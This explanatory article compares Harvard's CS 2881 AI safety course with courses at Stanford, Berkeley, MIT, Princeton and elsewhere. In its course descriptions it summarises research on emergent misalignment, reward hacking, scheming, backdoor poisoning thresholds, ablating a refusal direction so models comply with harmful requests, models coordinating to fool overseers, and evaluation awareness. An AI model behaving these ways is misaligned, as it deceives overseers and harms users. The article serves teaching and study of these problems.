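# Harvard's CS 2881 AI safety course: how it compares with other courses and how it was received

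## What CS 2881 is and how it runs

CS 2881R is a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard University. The computer scientist Boaz Barak first taught it in fall 2025 and taught it again in fall 2026. Barak also works part time on the alignment team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He disclosed this potential conflict of interest on the course page.

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse, loss of control or effects on society. Barak took a broad view of it even before the course had a syllabus. His post asking for ideas, *Call for suggestions* (2025), listed arms races, surveillance and bias among the things that could go wrong. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals and follow the rules its developers or users intend. A coding assistant that fails to fix a program and instead types in the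 result the user said to expect has an alignment problem. Guarding a model's files against theft is part of AI safety but not of alignment.

People disagree about what form the intended goals and rules should take when written down. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by three students, Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang (2025), lists the options Barak gave in the first lecture. A developer can state a few abstract principles, like Asimov's laws of robotics, train the model toward good character, as Anthropic does with its model Claude, or write a long specification of how the model should behave in particular situations. Such a specification works more like a legal code and, like a legal code, has gaps.

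The catalog lists the course as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety". Departments use topics courses to offer changing subjects under one number without committing to repeat any of them, so Harvard could offer this course without creating a permanent one on AI safety. Barak had earlier taught a seminar on the theory of neural networks, *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, under nearly the same heading, and he planned the safety course in roughly the same format.

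Students could count CS 2881 toward a degree. In Harvard's course evaluation (2025), 22 students ticked "elective" as a reason for enrolling and 14 ticked "concentration or department requirement" (a concentration is Harvard's word for a major). Students could tick more than one reason and were not asked which requirement they meant. The course probably filled a slot that many other advanced computer science courses could also have filled.

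### Admission in 2025

Barak announced the course to Harvard and MIT students in July 2025. MIT students could take it because the two universities let students register for each other's courses. In the announcement, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak said enrollment was capped because discussion works badly in a large class and computing power costs money. Applicants had to submit a programming assignment, Homework Zero, by August 4, a month before the first lecture. Barak offered each of them up to $40 toward renting computers for it.

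In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching fellow Roy Rinberg reports that 274 people filled out an interest form. The staff then chose among applicants by their Homework Zero score, interest and background. The class had 65 students according to Harvard's evaluation, or about 70 according to Rinberg. That is roughly one place for every four forms, though it isn't an acceptance rate, since some of the 274 may never have done the homework.

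About half of those admitted were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students. Rinberg guesses that perhaps a fifth of the graduate students were doing PhDs. The formal prerequisites were fairly demanding: proofs, probability, information theory, an undergraduate course in machine learning, and enough Python to train a basic neural network.

### Homework Zero

In Homework Zero, students had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The homework followed *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect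 with much less computing power.

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security hole, with no warning about it. Nothing in the examples concerns ethics, politics or the model's opinion of people.

They then asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to code, for example what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers were startling, such as that AI should enslave humans.

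To measure how often this happened, the researchers had a second model grade every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which a model can produce if fine-tuning damages it. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

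In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it in order to teach a security class. The effect went away, so it depends on the context in which the model learns to supply the code as well as on the code itself.

Turner and colleagues trained models on bad advice in plain language, including risky financial advice, instead of insecure code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for an earlier open model trained on insecure code. The effect also appeared in models with only 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the earlier work on open models had used 32 billion.

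Turner and colleagues also got emergent misalignment by training a single rank-one correction to the model. They used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. At rank one, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts d + k numbers instead of d × k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that is 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

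This made the finding usable as an entrance test on a $40 budget. Applicants had to fine-tune a model, question it and score its answers, which are most of the steps in the course's later experiments.

### A week in the course

The class met on Thursdays for 2 hours and 45 minutes. Before each session, students read a few papers on Perusall, a website where a class can comment on a text together. The first week's readings were chosen to present opposing views. One argued that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, while *AI 2027* told a story in which AI systems improve themselves to superhuman level within about five years. Barak read the comments to see what had confused students. He wrote in a mid-semester post, *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), that many students, though not all, left substantive comments.

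Classes included a lecture by Barak or a guest, discussion, and usually a short experiment that a group of students had run on that week's subject. Barak called the course a "tasting menu", and the schedule on the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), fits that description.

| 2025 session | Topic | Outside speakers on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Introduction | |
| September 11 | Modern LLM training | |
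| September 18 | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
| September 25 | Model specifications and compliance | |
| October 2 | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
| October 9 | Recursive self-improvement | |
| October 16 | Capabilities vs. safety | |
| October 23 | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
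| October 30 | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| November 6 | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI) |
| November 13 | Emotional reliance and persuasion | |
| November 20 | Military and surveillance applications | |
| December 4 | AI 2035: possible futures | |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Prompt injection is hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task. Scheming is pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

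Barak had also confirmed Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, bringing the total to eleven outside speakers, four of them from OpenAI. Barak wrote that he was trying to avoid "canned talks" and to fit each guest's talk to what the class had already seen, which was one reason he did not have a guest at every session.

The student experiments took about 15 minutes to present and were not graded. In the one planned for the second week, for example, students would take the names of 10,000 notable people and give each name i a score P<sub>i</sub>. A program would choose a name X with probability proportional to exp(P<sub>i</sub>), start a model's prompt with "You are X", and run the model on a benchmark. A policy-gradient algorithm would then raise the scores of names with good benchmark results, so that the program chose them more often. This is a toy version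 of reinforcement learning, which was part of that week's lecture, but the only thing learned is which name to use in the prompt.

In the first week, Valerio Pepe tested the reverse of the effect in Homework Zero. Instead of asking whether bad examples in one area spoil a model's behavior elsewhere, he asked whether good examples improve it. According to Chooi and colleagues' notes, Pepe built 6,000 bioethics questions by varying 50 original ones. He had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, answer them with instructions to apply four principles of bioethics, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers with the instructions removed. Its average alignment score on questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

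In a second run, Pepe fine-tuned the model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts, with no ethical content added, and its alignment score on Betley's questions rose from 76.6 to 87.85. The training answers in the bioethics run also came from the model itself, so some of that run's five-point gain may have nothing to do with bioethics. The two runs used different questions and judges, so the sizes of their gains aren't comparable. The judge in the bioethics run was also another copy of the same small model. When Pepe trained on answers from other sources, mostly stronger models, alignment barely changed and coherence fell from 86.7 to 75.4. This is a lot for fifteen minutes of class time, and Barak thought the experiments that failed were worth presenting too.

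### Graded work

The graded assignments were a mini-project in the middle of the term and a final project. For the mini-project, groups picked one of five papers, reproduced a result from it, and tested whether the result held under a small change of their own, such as a different prompt, model or dataset.

For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend the replication format or try something more open-ended. For open-ended projects, the staff looked for a review of earlier work, a sound evaluation and an argument for why the research would matter. Each group wrote a one-page proposal and had to meet a teaching fellow about it. The paper, 5 to 10 pages in the style of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, was due on December 3, and students brought printed posters to class a week later. The distinction between the two kinds of project was loose.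 For example, Rinberg counts a project on AI-induced psychosis as open-ended, though its title includes the words "Study Reproduction".

Barak reimbursed about $50 of computing costs per group for the mini-project and up to $500 per final project. Reimbursements for the roughly 23 final projects could have totaled at most about $11,500, but Rinberg says most students spent far less than their allowance.

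The course also encouraged students to use generative AI "as much as they can", for both studying and assignments, but warned them that it would expect more ambitious work in return. This complicates grading because a coding agent can rerun a published paper's code with little help. Rinberg therefore looked for tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. A grader can quickly compare a reproduced figure with the original, and the required twist makes students go beyond the existing code. He thought this worked decently in 2025 but acknowledged that better AI tools might make the tasks too easy.

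Rinberg also argues for replication more generally. He describes many AI safety papers as having the flavor of "we tried a thing and it worked", and he thinks a university is a good place to find out when those methods stop working.

One final project, "Feeling the Strength but Not the Source", did almost exactly that. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that a language model can sometimes detect and name a concept that they insert into its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They took this as a limited form of introspection. A concept such as "ocean" corresponds roughly to a direction v in the space of those numbers. The experimenter adds a multiple of v to an activation h, giving h + αv, and asks the model whether it notices an inserted thought and what the thought is about.

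The students repeated this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model small enough for a class budget. According to the abstract on Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), they reproduced the result at 20% accuracy, but the ability proved fragile when they changed the prompts. The model did better on a narrower task, classifying the strength of the insertion (the size of α) with up to 70% accuracy.

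The two percentages measure different things. A model is unlikely to name the right concept by luck, so even one success in five suggests more than chance. The 70% is harder to interpret, because the score expected from guessing depends on how many levels of strength there are to choose from, and "up to" means that it was the best result. The model may also just be detecting that a strong insertion has disturbed its text. The students' own conclusion was modest. They call the introspection "partial", narrow and prompt-sensitive, which is more useful than a bare confirmation would have been.

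Other groups' projects were less like replications. One group fine-tuned 175 copies of a Llama model to measure how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behavior. The backdoor reached 50% activation when 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, the same data produced a backdoor in some runs but not in others, so such results may be unreliable when they come from a single run.

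### What changed in fall 2026

Barak kept Homework Zero and Perusall for the second year and changed much of the syllabus. The 13 session topics for fall 2026 include cyber capabilities, biosecurity, the regulation of frontier models (the most capable ones) and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should consider). None of these had its own session in 2025. Regulation, for instance, was a sub-topic under emotional reliance and persuasion.

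The speakers changed too. Student notes on the blog of Barak (2026) cover the first six lectures:

- Carlini returned on September 10, this time to talk about cyber capabilities.
- Barak taught the session on how developers train and run modern language models on September 17.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, spoke about recursive self-improvement on September 24. The 2025 class had only read Kokotajlo's scenario.
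- The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones took the economics session on October 1, which in 2025 had gone to OpenAI's chief economist.
- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, covered grading, reward hacking and alignment on October 8.

The note-takers included sophomores and juniors as well as students in a joint engineering and business degree, so the course is still a graduate course with many undergraduates.

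The teaching staff grew from four fellows to seven, and some of the new fellows had taken the course. In 2025, students published their notes and experiments on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and *CS 2881r* (habryka, 2025) collects them on one page. Three of the usernames on that page match 2026 teaching fellows, including Siwek, who helped write the notes on the first lecture.

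The second edition also moved onto Canvas, Harvard's standard course website. In 2025 the staff had sent messages on Slack, assigned readings on Perusall, collected work through Google Forms and kept the syllabus on Barak's personal site. At least one student complained that nothing was on Canvas.

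## AI safety courses at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and other universities

Several universities taught AI safety before Harvard did, and Barak had spoken in one of their courses, Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), taught by Peter Henderson. In his talk in March 2025, six months before CS 2881 began, Barak described training models to recall and reason about written safety rules before they answer. Henderson also invited Nicholas Carlini, who spoke at Harvard that September.

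Princeton had offered a course on the subject before Henderson's seminar. When Barak asked for ideas in *Call for suggestions*, Elad Hazan replied with a link to a Princeton course on AI safety and alignment from two years earlier. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, which ran in fall 2023, dealt largely with how machines can learn goals from people and had a session on existential risk near the end.

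Roger Grosse taught an alignment course at the University of Toronto in early 2024 and believed it was the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university. Three of the four earlier courses were less than six months old. Grosse spent about half the term on idealized models of powerful AI, such as a planner that always finds the best plan, or a predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its observations. Nobody can build these in full, but researchers can prove things about how they would behave, then change an assumption and see which conclusions still hold. The second half covered language models, including training from human feedback, interpretability, and ways to supervise systems whose work is hard for people to check.

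### Six courses compared

The table below covers six courses at five universities. Two are at Stanford: *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* and CS120, an introduction to AI safety offered in the fall (Stanford University, 2024). The others are UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a reading group that some students can take for credit; MIT's *C42 AI Alignment*; Henderson's seminar; and UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026).

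| Course | Level and preparation | Student work and grading | Instructors | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, CS120 | Introductory, with an optional recap of machine learning | Weekly quizzes, a final project (one third), two peer reviews (one tenth) | Max Lamparth | Fall 2024, fall 2025 |
| Stanford University, MS&E338 | Recommended: graduate machine learning and a course on agents | An opinion, review or research paper | – | – |
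| UC Berkeley, Stat 298 | Graduate; comfort with technical papers | Attendance, participation and a group project, for 2 units | Will Fithian, Wes Holliday, Sean Richardson | Spring 2026 |
| MIT, 6.S051 | Undergraduate, open to all | Problem sets, response papers, a research project | Bailey Flanigan, Bernardo Zacka | Spring 2026 |
| Princeton University, COS 598A | Advanced seminar | Debates (35%), participation (15%), project (50%) | Peter Henderson | Spring 2025 |
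| UMass Amherst, CS 690S | Recommended: graduate machine learning and some reinforcement learning | Reading critiques, homework and quizzes (20% each), project (40%) | Scott Niekum | Spring 2026, fall 2026 |

None of these seems to have had an entrance test like Homework Zero. CS120 was especially open to beginners, and Lamparth pointed students who had never read an AI research paper to guides on how to read one. The lectures covered human preferences, training data, adversarial attacks and interpretability, and one dealt with the problems of treating AI systems as if they were people. For the final project, students could write a literature review or policy recommendations instead of running experiments.

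The project and peer reviews made up about 43% of the grade in CS120, and quizzes testing students' understanding of the lectures and readings presumably made up most of the rest. Harvard's two graded projects required students to produce a result, which is harder without a background in machine learning.

### Stanford's theory and Harvard's experiments

MS&E338 is about as technical as the Harvard course but approaches the subject differently. Its notes begin with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. They then present a formal model of an agent and its human operator, and use it to analyze reward hacking, uncertainty about the reward, and how an agent can learn the reward from people.

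*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, is on the reading list and is a good example of the method. A robot is about to take an action that has some value U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
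- It can propose the action and leave the person free to switch it off. The person allows the action only if U is positive, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

The third option, waiting, is never worth less than the other two. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the action in the bad case. A robot that maximizes expected value for the person will therefore leave the off switch alone.

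The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that U is 10, waiting gains it nothing. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting can even be worse than acting.

This result holds for any agent that fits the assumptions, including agents that nobody has built yet, which is the main attraction of theory for a course on superintelligence. But it is far from obvious that a language model fits those assumptions, and checking would take experiments. Harvard's students start instead with a model they can download and measure. Their findings are about real systems but may not apply to later ones.

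Barak chose the empirical approach deliberately. A commenter on his call for ideas suggested including some theory about how an agent could trust a more capable agent whose actions it can't predict. Barak replied that such questions were close to his background in computational complexity, where researchers study how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's claims. But he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter answered that "there's no rigorous empirical science without some kind of theory" and pointed out that Barak hadn't taught cryptography purely empirically. This objection seems fair, since safety research, like cryptography, has to consider adversaries that nobody has encountered yet. Grosse's course in Toronto included both approaches, which left less time for each.

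The Stanford course is also much narrower. It leaves out misuse, bias, misinformation and how to govern a world with superintelligence, so Harvard's sessions on economic impacts and on military and surveillance applications would fall outside its scope.

### Berkeley and MIT

Two statisticians and a philosopher organized the Berkeley reading group, which met on Fridays for an hour and a half in spring 2026. Each week, one member presented one or two papers for 45 minutes, and then the group discussed them. The first four weeks were about what interpretability is for, including a week on neuroscience, followed by nine weeks on methods and two on their limits.

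A recurring question in the middle part was when changing something inside a model helps to explain it, and when the change is merely a "control knob". In one of the readings, for example, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction r in the activations of chat models that is closely tied to refusing requests. If r has length one, replacing each activation h with h − (r·h)r removes the part of h that lies along r. After this change, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added r instead, the models refused harmless requests.

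The direction r therefore controls refusal, but that doesn't explain how the model recognizes a harmful request or whether r has other functions. The last reading on the schedule, by Simon Lermen and colleagues (2025), raises the more troubling possibility that language models that help with interpretability could coordinate to fool the people overseeing them.

An earlier Berkeley course, *Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety*, has its lectures on YouTube. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative also runs a DeCal, Berkeley's name for a course that students teach.

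MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is a student reading group, but MIT also has a for-credit course taught by Flanigan and Zacka. Both work in political science, and Flanigan also has an appointment in computing. Their course treats alignment as a problem of politics as much as engineering. It covers whose values developers should build into a system when people disagree about what it should do, and how developers should find out what those values are.

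Topics in the MIT course include how decisions by an AI system differ from decisions by a bureaucracy, which also applies general rules to particular people, and whether technical methods for collecting preferences can capture people's considered judgments. A person asked to pick the better of two answers may pick quickly, and differently than they would after thinking or talking it over. Stanford's MS&E338 sets aside the problem of combining conflicting preferences, which is roughly where the MIT course starts.

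### Debating a paper and replicating it

Students in Henderson's Princeton seminar tested published claims, as Harvard's students did, but mainly by debating them. Starting in the second week, each class had two debates, and every student had to join two over the semester. A typical panel had five students and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. One student presented the paper in at most eight minutes. Two others then criticized it as conference reviewers would, and two defended it before the rest of the class joined in.

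Critics had to be specific, so if they called the experiments unconvincing, they had to say which experiment was missing. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate on a reviewer's scale from 1 to 10, and the staff shared both sets of scores with the class.

In a discussion of "Emergent Misalignment", a student acting as critic might object that training a model on insecure code could cause misalignment whatever the user's reason for requesting the code. A proponent could point to the control Betley and colleagues ran, in which users requested the code for a security class. Both students would learn to connect a claim to its evidence without renting a computer. But if the critic asks whether the result holds for a model the paper doesn't cover, someone has to train that model to find out.

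A replication project can test suspicions about a paper's results. A critic could have suspected that the introspection result depended on the wording of the prompts, but the Harvard group had to run other prompts to confirm it. Debates take less time, so Princeton's schedule had room for about 20 over the semester, while each Harvard group worked on one paper for its mini-project.

The change in audience scores is harder to interpret. It measures how far the panel persuaded the class, and a skilled speaker can persuade people with a weak argument. A failed replication isn't conclusive either, because the students may have made mistakes in their code, but other people can rerun it.

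Barak knew about the debates before he settled on a syllabus. A commenter on his call for ideas recommended Henderson's course and thought the debates helped students engage more deeply with the papers. Debates also make students answer objections on the spot, which is an advantage now that they can use AI for most coursework.

Scott Niekum's students at UMass Amherst may use generative AI for their assignments, as Harvard's may, but they also take frequent short quizzes in class without it. Niekum designs these so that students who did the assignments without relying too much on AI shouldn't need to study for the quizzes. Harvard instead raised its expectations for the finished work, which gives less direct evidence of what each student understands.

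### AI safety's place in the degree

We can judge how settled a subject is in a degree by whether the university repeats the course, counts it toward the degree, and requires students to take it.

Several of these courses have run more than once. Stanford University scheduled CS120 again for fall 2025, and Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026), from the shared catalog of UMass Amherst and four nearby colleges, lists Niekum as teaching alignment again in fall 2026. Princeton's case is perhaps the most encouraging, since the subject there passed from one professor to another. CS120 may depend more on one person, because Stanford describes Lamparth as its creator and as a postdoctoral fellow, which is usually a temporary job.

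Stanford's CS329T, a related course on making applications of language models trustworthy, is older than any of these. It covers privacy, fairness and adversarial attacks, among other topics. Stanford first offered it in spring 2021, and it was in at least its fourth edition by fall 2024. Two of its three instructors then had email addresses at Snowflake and Google, so Barak isn't the only person to teach this kind of material while working at a technology company.

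Other universities have joined in. At least ten universities and colleges had a course, or a reading group with credit, that dealt with AI safety or alignment in the 2025–26 academic year. Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and UMass Amherst are five of them. The rest vary a good deal:

- UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) was a full course. The AI company Thinking Machines gave its students access to Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models.
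- UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) ran in the winter quarter.
- Chenhao Tan's spring 2026 course on language models at the University of Chicago gave alignment five of its 18 lectures. The University of Chicago schedule included one on emergent misalignment, with the paper by Betley and colleagues as a reading.
- The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) took five days in October. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures, but Fazl Barez, the lecturer, reserved the labs for one doctoral program.
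- Five Colleges' *Computer Science 227* (2025) was an undergraduate course at Amherst College on stating safety properties in mathematical language and checking that a system has them.

Ten is a minimum, and Grosse's five included only regular courses on alignment, so comparing the two counts doesn't give a growth rate. The total also depends on what "safety" means. Madeleine Udell's *MS&E 318* (2026) at Stanford, on "constrained and safe AI", requires a background in optimization and is partly about language models. Someone counting courses on loss of control might leave it out.

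The courses count toward degrees in different ways. Harvard students could count CS 2881 as an elective. Master's students in computer science at Stanford can use CS329T to meet a breadth requirement in "Computing and Society". Students in Oxford's doctoral program pass the five-day course as a module if they take part in the labs and write a 1,500-word report on one way that alignment can fail.

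MIT's alignment course carries 12 units, but it is unclear whether they count toward a computer science degree. MIT's *Spring 2026 Subjects* (2026) lists 14 subjects from the department of electrical engineering and computer science, and it names a requirement that each can satisfy, except for the alignment course and one on computational textiles. The subjects that can satisfy a requirement include a graduate course on ethical machine learning and one on cryptography and machine learning that covers some alignment.

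None of these courses appears to be compulsory for a computer science degree. Ethics has more formal support, since CS2023, the undergraduate computer science guidelines from the professional societies ACM, IEEE Computer Society and AAAI, includes an area called "Society, Ethics, and the Profession". The guidelines are only recommendations, and a department could probably follow them by teaching privacy, bias and professional responsibility without covering reward hacking or scheming.

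Courses on the ethics and policy of AI are also older. A 2018 course at Columbia University had readings on the legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, and sessions on national security and autonomous weapons. Such courses mainly cover how people should use AI and who gets hurt when they use it badly. AI safety includes some of this, but it also covers whether developers can get a system to do what they intend. Law schools have their own courses. Harvard Law Bulletin's *'We don't know what the risks are'* (2026) covers one at Harvard Law School on the law's role in regulating AI.

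Universities can also teach AI safety as a normal part of a general AI course. In spring 2021, the final lecture of CS 188, UC Berkeley's general AI course, argued that the standard way of designing AI leads to a loss of human control as systems become more intelligent. The summary slide ended with "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". This was four years before Harvard had a separate AI safety course.

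## Introduction to ML Safety and BlueDot Impact's courses

Someone who can't get into a university seminar can still study AI safety through an open course or a facilitated cohort. Anyone can use an open course's lectures, readings or assignments without enrolling at a university. A facilitated cohort is a small group that works through a set curriculum with a discussion leader, for no university credit. Dan Hendrycks's Introduction to ML Safety (ML stands for machine learning) is an open course that has also had cohorts. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact teaches mostly through cohorts.

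### Introduction to ML Safety

Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had worked on the course for eight months when the Center announced it in August 2022. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* explains that most existing material suited readers who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The Center also wanted to reach machine learning researchers who might be more skeptical. It hoped professors would teach the course, so Hendrycks structured it like an ordinary university course, with lectures, readings and assignments.

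The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* requires roughly as much preparation as Harvard's course. It lists a solid background in machine learning and deep learning as a prerequisite. For students without one, the Center recommends six weeks of an MIT course followed by 13 lectures from the University of Michigan. Students working alone have to judge whether they are ready.

The course's *Schedule* lists 23 lectures, all but one of which are recorded. They begin with deep learning and safety engineering, including how accidents happen in complex systems, and end with existential risk. Five lectures have coding assignments, which cover deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, Trojans (hidden backdoors) and machine ethics.

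### Four kinds of safety problem

The middle of the course follows a division that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, proposed a year earlier. Two of Hendrycks's three co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman, later spoke at Harvard. They divided the subject into four problems:

- **Robustness** is making models that withstand attackers and rare events. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt.
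- **Monitoring** is detecting hazards, such as misuse, hidden backdoors and abilities that nobody expected. It includes calibration: when a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.
- **Alignment** is building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, because the score was a poor stand-in for winning the race.
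- **Systemic safety** is using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks on the computers it runs on or bad decisions by institutions.

Alignment here means more than getting a system to do what its developers intend, since Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about companies that intend the wrong thing.

In the course, Hendrycks connects these categories to the disaster risk equation from safety engineering:

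risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

*Summary of ML Safety Course* uses flu to illustrate the equation risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The hazard is how common and severe the flu is, exposure is how often a person meets carriers, and vulnerability depends on things like age and health. In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety lowers risk more generally. Halving any one factor halves the risk, so a developer who can't fully align a model can still make it safer by monitoring it. These factors are hard to quantify for an AI system, so the equation is mainly useful as a checklist.

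The boundaries between the categories also seem loose. The 2021 paper put honesty under monitoring, because people can supervise a model better if it reports what it believes, while the course puts it under alignment. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an oil and gas engineer who completed the course, praised the safety engineering approach but called the four concepts "rather fuzzy" and wanted more concrete accounts of how AI could cause harm.

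The Center's course description also calls the alignment section "Control". This could confuse a student in 2026, because "AI control" now usually means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

### An assignment on fooling a classifier

The coding assignment on adversarial robustness accompanies a lecture on projected gradient descent, a standard method of attacking an image classifier. The classifier's loss, L, is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A student implementing the attack would do the following:

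1. Take an image x that the model labels correctly as y, and choose a limit ε on how far any pixel value may change.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would make the model more wrong.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the harmful direction.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection, Π.
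5. Repeat the last three steps, then see whether the model still gives the right label.

Each round computes x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π(x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L(x<sub>t</sub>, y))). This attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the student picks a particular wrong label and changes the pixels to push the model's prediction toward it.

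Changes too small to notice can work because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small color image by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing each value by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the total increases it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.017.

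Students can check this work without a teacher by measuring the model's accuracy before and after the attack. But the outcome is known in advance, so they get less practice judging new claims than they would in Harvard's replication projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned researchers against relying too heavily on this setup. A real attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Malware only has to get past the detector, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image.

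### What happened when the Center graded the work

In summer 2022 the Center ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online program for about 100 students, mostly undergraduates, that included Hendrycks's course. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* is an unusually frank account of the program by its project manager, Thomas Woodside.

More than 450 people applied, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Teaching assistants graded the assignments, usually with a pass mark of 70%, and students who failed could resubmit. Students had to summarize each assigned paper and name a nontrivial strength and weakness. They could choose from 16 office hours a week.

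Forty-seven percent of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the program. Students learned machine learning from the beginning, which left about two weeks for safety instead of the planned three. Discussions went less well because there weren't enough teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students sat in breakout rooms with their cameras off.

The Center paid each student a stipend of $4,500 for nine weeks. At that rate, stipends for the 63 graduates would come to about $280,000. Most graduates said they couldn't have taken part without the stipend. But Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled planning to copy everything. He thought the stipend probably made the plagiarism worse but was still worth paying.

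Later versions were lighter. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* describes an eight-week course from February to April, with required homework and coding. *Skill up in ML for AI safety* gives the workload as five hours a week.

### Whether the course is still current

The lectures remain free online, but there is little sign that anyone is updating them. By 2026, the course's code repository had not changed in almost two years, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks repositories. In March 2026, the course website still invited people to express interest in the "next semester" without giving a date, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course*.

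None of the lecture descriptions mentions training from human feedback, model specifications, prompt injection or ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. The lecture on transparency covers heatmaps that show which pixels or words affected an answer. This approach is older than the work on models' activations that Harvard and Berkeley students read. Emergent misalignment is also missing, because Betley and colleagues didn't describe it until 2025.

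Some of the older material has lasted better. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that advanced AI might learn to evade monitoring, much as some digital organisms did. Those organisms evolved to detect when a researcher was testing them, "played dead" during the test, and behaved differently afterward. Student groups now study this behavior in AI as "evaluation awareness".

Hendrycks has since turned to a broader audience. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the ML Safety course under educational resources and the newer textbook and online course, "AI Safety, Ethics, and Society", as an active project. The Center's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* also points to a free version on Coursera, with modules on what AI can do, its major risks, and governance. The newer course, which the Center calls "non-technical", updates some of the subject matter and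 adds much more on society, but it doesn't replace the coding assignments.

### How BlueDot Impact began

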